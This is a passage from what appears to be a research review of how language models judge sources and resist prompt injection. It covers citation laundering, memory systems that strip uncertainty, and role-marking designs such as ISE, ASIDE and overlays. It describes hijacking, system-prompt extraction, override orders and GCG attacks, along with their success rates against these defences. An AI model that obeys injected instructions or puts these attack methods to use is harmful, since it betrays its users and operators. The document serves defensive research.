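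Appeals to authority, such as a reference to the *World Factbook*, were among the most persuasive. Reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes…") and statements that the claim might be true were among the least persuasive. A careful reader would treat them in roughly the same way. Hearsay ("I've heard that…") was not significantly more or less persuasive than average.

Other wordings were especially persuasive despite having little to do with evidence, including commands to remember the claim, formal language, and the tone people use with small children. Suppositions also ranked high, but a model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be following the supposition rather than accepting it as true. The main results are rankings averaged across models, so they don't show how often any particular wording succeeds.

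Turkish speakers often have to choose a verb ending that reflects how they know about a past event. The ending *-DI* usually suggests direct knowledge or strong commitment, and *-mIş* suggests inference or hearsay. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that attributed an event to a trustworthy or untrustworthy source. For example, news about the water supply came from the municipality's text message or from the lady next door. Participants used *-DI* 48.5% of the time when the source was trustworthy and 36.5% when it was untrustworthy, although the information was second-hand in both cases.

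The researchers gave ten models a larger set of such sentences. Among completions with one of the two endings, Gemma-3-27B used *-DI* 9.6 points more often for trustworthy sources, compared with 15.9 points for the human participants. An explicit instruction to use the past tense raised Gemma's difference to 13.4 points. Orbita, a Turkish model, used *-DI* 14.0 points less often for trustworthy sources. Most of the others had weak or unstable effects, or rarely produced a usable ending. A model can fail this test because its Turkish is poor or because it strongly favors *-DI*, so the failures are weak evidence about how it evaluates sources.

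### Many pages with one origin

A search tool may return several pages that all copied a claim from the same place. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. They wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented facts, such as the year a fictional town was founded. The citations in each set led back to one weak origin, for instance an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. For 96 of the facts, they also wrote a version with independent primary records.

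Twelve models answered questions about these facts and said how well established the answers were. Seven presented the poorly sourced claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5% of cases, and still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-sourced claims. When one of the pages included an explicit warning that the claim came from a single unsupported source, no model called it established more than 4% of the time.

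Agreement between several sources may have misled the models. The six that made the most such errors cited it when explaining 79% of their mistaken answers.

The low error rates of some models also had a simpler explanation than careful tracing of citations, which was that the origin sounded doubtful. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues removed this cue by writing every page in the same neutral style. They changed only two citations, which determined whether the pages had one origin or two. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model called established.

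| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded strongly to the citations. Sonnet and Haiku had done well in the first test because the original post sounded unreliable. When the wording was neutral, they accepted most of the claims that had a single origin. They would therefore be more likely to accept a false claim if its first author had stated it without any sign of doubt.

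### Summaries, handoffs and stored memories

In many AI systems, one model reads the documents and writes a summary, and another answers the question from that summary alone. The second model can take doubts about the sources into account only if the summary includes them. Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise each set of pages and to fill in a label describing the quality of the claim's sources. The label was right for 97 of the 100 weak claims. When GPT-4o then answered from its own summary, it described 76 of these 100 claims as established if the label was left out, and 3 if it was included.

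GPT-4o had identified the problem but left it out of the summary. The second model could not have corrected this by tracking sources internally, because its input no longer contained the necessary information. Memory systems for group chats have a similar weakness when they overwrite one person's claim with another's.

Labels help only if they are correct. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled just 23 of the weak claims, and attaching its labels only reduced the number it called established from 96 to 73. When four OpenAI models received labels from Claude Opus instead, they called none of the weak claims established and accepted all the well-sourced ones. Labels from GPT-4.1-mini wrongly described 41 of the weak claims as independently sourced. With those labels, the four models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. The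 models were not given the source pages, so they could not check the sources themselves.

Long-term memory systems can also remove uncertainty. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into facts for later use. In these tests, both products always rewrote a tentative remark about a person's access rights as a confident statement. A simpler memory that stored the original words kept the uncertainty.

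Kwon then examined how this affects an agent that approves or refuses access requests. Five models received the same false claim about a person's access rights in several wordings, directly in the prompt. When the wording was confident, they wrongly approved about 81% of requests in nearly every case, whether the claim had no stated source, came from a user or appeared to come from an official record. The 81% mostly reflects the mix of requests in the test. When the wording was tentative, they wrongly approved 0% to 40%. The source clearly affected only Claude Haiku, which approved 47% of requests when a confident claim came from a user.

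In further tests, wording that marked the claim as hearsay was the least effective kind of hedge, which is consistent with the small discount that Jhang found. The agents almost entirely disregarded the source, whereas the models tested by Schuster and colleagues preferred institutions. Those models had to choose between two conflicting claims, while the agents had only one claim to go on, so a source may matter more when claims conflict.

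These errors don't require an attacker. In some of Kwon's test conversations, a person's access rights were described correctly at the time but later changed. When the same conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent made no wrong approvals. When the conversation didn't mention the change, the old information stayed in memory as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. There were only four conversations of each kind, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often in practice.

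Simple warnings did not solve the problem. Marking a stored fact as unverified worked for only some models. An instruction to distrust the memory prevented wrong approvals, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Kwon had better results when the agents could check a second source, a reliable directory. The three models tested then made the right decision every time, although this depends on the directory being right. Telling the memory system to preserve the speaker's uncertainty also reduced wrong approvals, from 45% to 10%, without making the agent hesitate over facts that the speaker had stated confidently.

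### From answers to internal representations

All these experiments measure answers, and a wrong answer may come from a flaw in the question rather than in the model. Jiao and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether models could tell first-hand from second-hand information. In a chain of people who pass on some news, only the person who hears it directly from the witness has first-hand testimony, and everyone after that has hearsay. But an early version of the prompt defined being "told" something as hearing it from a specific named person. Everyone further down the chain had also heard the news from a named person, so the models put them in the same category. An audit found that the models' apparent failures to track the chain exactly matched this faulty definition.

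With a corrected definition, several models made no mistakes, but others still did. GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified 44 of 60 second-hand reports as first-hand. GPT-4o made no such errors when it had to work out who told whom from ordinary sentences, but made 29 when it received this information as an explicit list. Testing GPT-4o in only one format would have misrepresented what it can do.

Models' explanations are also uncertain evidence of their internal processing, because a model can represent something that its explanation leaves out, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its decision. Kwon examined the reasons that agents gave for wrongly approving requests based on hearsay. The weak basis for the claim appeared in 18 of Claude Sonnet's 19 explanations, even though Sonnet had approved the requests. It appeared in none of the explanations from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B.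 This difference does not establish that only Sonnet represented the uncertainty.

The same caution applies to the swapped track records. Zhang and colleagues state that their test of whether a model can identify the better source measures behaviour, not internal state. Qwen3.8-27B may compare the two records only when asked to, by looking back at the relevant part of the prompt, and so have no representation of the better source while choosing between the answers. Or it may represent the better source throughout but not use that information in its choice. Both possibilities fit a recognition score of 99.5% and an effect of zero.

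GPT-6 Sol's perfect score shows that the track records determined its choices in these scenarios. The model could have stored a reliability estimate with each claim or looked up the records when it had to choose, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Because the prompt gave the records as numbers, the score also doesn't show that the model would use reliability it had to infer from an outlet's reputation.

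Researchers could test these possibilities in the Qwen models, whose weights are available. They would train a probe to detect which observer has the better record, using activations from the end of the question about which answer to support. They would have to vary the order of the observers and the wording of the records so that the probe couldn't rely on either. If the probe failed on this question but worked on one about the records, the model would probably be comparing the records only when asked. If the probe succeeded on the question about which answer to support, researchers could patch in the activations from the version with the records swapped. If the answer didn't change, that would suggest that the model represents which source is better but doesn't use it. Adding the principle for weighing evidence made Qwen3.5-27B follow the better record much more often. Repeating the patch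 with that principle added would show whether the principle connects an existing representation to the answer or makes the model compute a new one.

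## Models built to mark the source of every token

Role tags mark only the start and end of each stretch of text, so a model has to infer the role of everything in between. Several groups have modified models so that every token carries a marker of its role. If models follow instructions in web pages because they represent the source of text too weakly, these markers should make them do so less. The groups' results test this explanation as long as the improvement comes from the markers and not from the training that accompanies them.

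### Shortcuts in role training

Training alone can fail to teach a model to distinguish who gave an order. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on OpenAI's training for the instruction hierarchy. They then gave it system messages with limits, such as a rule to refuse requests for specific investment advice, and added an order to ignore the limits. The model should reject this order from the user but accept it from the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when the order came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message. The original model refused 100% and 74%, respectively. Training had therefore made the model less sensitive to who gave the order, apparently because it had learned to react to the wording instead.

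To prevent the model from succeeding by memorising attacks, the researchers next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples and used attacks only for testing. In one example, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should answer "Hypothetical" instead of replying to the question. After training, the model resisted 33% of attempts to hijack a password checker, up from 4%.

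In one of the remaining failures, the system message asked for a password check, the user asked for a grammar check of the phrase "Access Granted", and the model did the grammar check. Tasks like the grammar check had appeared in system messages during training, so the model seemed to treat certain kinds of task as coming from the system message. When Wang and colleagues tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages, the replies hardly changed.

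Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to hijacking to 72%, but the model then relied on another shortcut, treating only the earliest text as the system's. In a simplified attack, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction. Meaningless tokens had a similar effect, and so did just raising the instruction's position numbers. Ye and colleagues later found a similar shortcut in gpt-oss-20b.

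Wang and colleagues expected other shortcuts to replace this one if they fixed it with more examples too, so they changed the tokens' position numbers instead. A model normally numbers its input tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their method leaves a gap of $d$ between the system and user messages, so if the last system token is number 8 and $d$ is 512, the first user token is number 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same.

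With the original training data, this raised resistance to attacks that try to extract the system message, from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma-2-9B. Training the role tags' vectors raised these figures only to 35% and 75%. The gap also made both models rely less on proximity to the start of the text, with little effect on ordinary tasks. However, Llama's resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, so a clearer boundary solved only part of the problem.

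### A vector for each role

An earlier design, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, marks roles more directly. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a second vector that depends only on the token's role:

$$x_m = E_{\text{token}}[t_m] + E_{\text{role}}[r_m].$$

Here $t_m$ is the token at position $m$, and $r_m$ is its role, which can be system, user, data or output. The software that assembles the input supplies the role, so an attacker can't change it by rewording the text. The model learns the four role vectors during fine-tuning.

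Wu and colleagues compared ISE with special tokens placed between instructions and data. After training on examples without attacks, Llama-2-13B resisted 50.6% of injections with the special tokens and 66.4% with ISE. When the training data included attacks, the figures were 99.2% and 99.8%, or 82.9% and 90.3% on attacks that differed from those in training. General usefulness barely changed. ISE increased resistance, but training on attacks increased it far more.

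### Rotating the data

ASIDE, a design that Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, introduced, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens alone. In two dimensions, the rotation is

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1).$$

Suppose the embedding of "send" is (3, 1). ASIDE leaves it unchanged in an instruction but rotates it to (−1, 3) in a web page. The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so ASIDE splits them into pairs and rotates each pair in this way. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model needs fine-tuning to process rotated text well.

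The researchers fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no attacks. They did this with ASIDE, with ISE, and with a standard design that used special tokens and a prompt to identify the data. To measure how well each version separated instructions from data, they inserted a small extra request into either the instructions or the data. The separation score is

$$S = \frac{\text{requests carried out in the instructions but not in the data}}{\text{requests carried out in the instructions}}.$$

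A model could get a high score by ignoring most extra requests wherever they appear, so the researchers also report how often it carried out those that appeared in the instructions (listed as "usefulness" in the table).

| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, ISE | Separation, ASIDE | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
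| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

ASIDE also improved separation in the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but usefulness fell from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral. Separation rose by 44.1 points in Mistral, but the higher separation score covers only a quarter of the requests. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the measure is unreliable for Mistral, because a separate test of general helpfulness showed no loss.

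ASIDE also made injections less successful, though many still worked. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for commands hidden in text, from 15.3% to 8.8% for commands hidden in code, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on the set of attacks that Wu and colleagues used. When the attack was in the user's own message, ASIDE reduced the success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and made little or no difference on two others.

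ISE performed much worse here than in Wu and colleagues' tests. It raised resistance only from 54.7% to 55.8%, even though both sets of tests used the same base model, Llama 2 13B, and the same kinds of attack. The two groups trained on different versions of the same dataset, so ISE's benefit may depend on training details.

### Inside an ASIDE model

Zverev and colleagues then trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of their prompts, the data was itself an instruction taken from another example, so wording was a poor guide to role. With ASIDE, the probe was 100% accurate from the embeddings onwards and stayed more accurate than with the other designs throughout the layers. The early score is expected because the rotation puts the role into the embedding. With ISE, the probe also started at 100%, but its accuracy later fell to about the standard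 model's level. The standard model needed several layers before a probe could separate the roles reliably.

The researchers also looked for a direction in each model that is active when text is an instruction. In requests hidden in the data, it was active on 39% of tokens in the standard model and 15% in the ASIDE model. But to find the direction in the ASIDE model, they used instructions with ordinary embeddings and other text with rotated ones, so the direction may partly detect the rotation.

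An intervention gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the rotated embeddings of a hidden request with ordinary ones and changed nothing else, the model carried out the request almost twice as often, so the mark on those tokens affects the answer.

This still doesn't show that the model uses the rotation as information about the source. Before fine-tuning, the model had learned to follow commands only from ordinary embeddings, so rotated commands may be worse at triggering that behaviour. Rotating the instructions instead of the data would test this. The roles would be just as distinct, so the improvement should remain if it comes from information about the role.

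### Marks at every layer

ISE's signal seems to weaken as it passes through the layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) therefore adds a role vector before every layer and another after the last. Each layer has its own set of vectors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama with three roles, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the total.

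The researchers trained all their designs the same way, with attacks included in the training. Simple attacks worked at most 3.8% of the time even before that training, so they couldn't distinguish the designs. The researchers therefore used GCG, an attack that requires access to the model's weights and repeatedly changes the tokens before the injected command to make the model more likely to follow it. These are GCG's success rates against models trained by comparing good answers with bad ones.

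| Model | Special tokens | ISE | Vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, vectors at every layer again gave the lowest attack success rates, from 4.1% to 22.6%, while the other designs ranged from 19.9% to 88%. Since the training was the same, the difference comes from how each design marks the roles. But Kariyappa and Suh ran the attack for only 50 or 200 steps, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

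### Source information or extra training?

In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) separates the effect of marking from the effect of training more directly. An overlay is a set of small networks that change the residual stream at chosen tokens before every layer except the first, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Penman trained one overlay for Qwen3.5-9B to mean "do not execute instructions in this span" and applied it to outside text. For comparison, Penman trained other versions of the model on the same examples.

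| Version | Separation | Usefulness | Successful hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Fine-tuned, no marks | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned, special tokens around the data | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Fixed weights, one learned vector per layer | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
| Fixed weights, overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning without marks raised separation almost as much as the overlay did. The unmarked model often carried out a request in the instructions and ignored the same request in the data, so it must have been able to tell the two apart using cues in the rest of the prompt. Before fine-tuning, it had the same cues but usually followed both requests. Much of the original failure therefore had a cause other than missing information about the source.

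The marked versions were better at rejecting requests in the data without also rejecting legitimate ones. But this advantage may come from leaving the weights unchanged, which limits any change in behaviour to the marked text. The version with special tokens also had source information, yet it lost nearly as much usefulness as the version with no marks.

Overlays can also override what the text looks like. When Penman trained overlays to mark code snippets with the wrong language, the model named the marked language every time. By contrast, role tags had a weaker effect than style on the models that Ye and colleagues probed. A mark can evidently override style if it acts throughout the layers and the model has learned what it means.

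### Attacks on marked models

An attacker can't remove an overlay by writing text, but the text still affects how the model responds to the overlay. Penman ran GCG, a gradient-based attack, with access to the weights, and it succeeded on 72% of 50 test items. Training the overlay further against such attacks reduced this to 14%. Another attack, in which a second model kept rewriting the injection, succeeded 10.8% of the time with the overlay and 97% without it.

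Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, report lower rates with a design that also restricts attention. It gives every token one of four source labels (system, assistant, user or untrusted) and adds a role vector to its embedding. It also adds a number to each attention score, much as Das did to direct audio models to one speaker:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}.$$

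$B$ starts out strongly negative when a user or assistant token attends to an untrusted token, and near zero otherwise, so the model largely ignores untrusted text. In Llama-3-8B with labels, GCG succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% with the same attack training but no labels, and 50.7% in the original model. Another attack that uses the model's weights succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% without labels.

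These results are weak evidence about whether models can use information about sources. With $B$ set to zero in the trained Llama model, 68% to 90% of ordinary injections succeeded, more than in the original model. The role vectors alone gave no protection, perhaps because $B$ was already blocking the text during training, so the model could do well without learning to use them.

$B$ also blocks harmless text. In the defence's training data, only the injected command had the untrusted label, while the surrounding passage had the same label as the user's text. Real software usually can't pick out the attacker's sentence. If it labelled a shop's whole web page as untrusted, the model could hardly read the opening hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content that has the untrusted label, and suggest using more labels.

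*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof is a reason to change the architecture, but it doesn't show that marking each token's source is enough. Researchers tested these designs on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well they would work in the largest models.

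### What a role mark leaves out

Even a perfect mark for data would not identify which document a claim came from. If one web page lists a shop's opening time as ten and another lists it as eleven, ASIDE applies the same rotation to the tokens of both pages. The rotation indicates only that neither page should be treated as a source of instructions, not which page is more reliable.

More detailed marks are possible. Wu and colleagues suggest separate vectors for web pages and tools, and Zverev and colleagues suggest further rotations for further roles. Penman showed that a model can learn to distinguish many marks. In one experiment, Penman used twelve overlays to represent visual features such as "underlined in blue" and applied them to up to ten stretches of a prompt. The model found the text with a given mark 99.5% of the time. When up to three marks overlapped, it identified all of them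 correctly 87.0% of the time.

The same method could give each document its own mark, perhaps "document 1" and "document 2", like the ordering IDs that models already use for characters. Penman did not test this. Researchers could do so by giving a model two documents that disagree and asking which one each claim came from, then swapping the marks while leaving the text unchanged. If the model's answers also swapped, it would be using the marks to identify the source.

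Marks for documents would still not cover every source. Software can record which message or page a token came from, but it usually can't identify who is speaking within it, so the baker's claim would get the same mark as the rest of the user's message.
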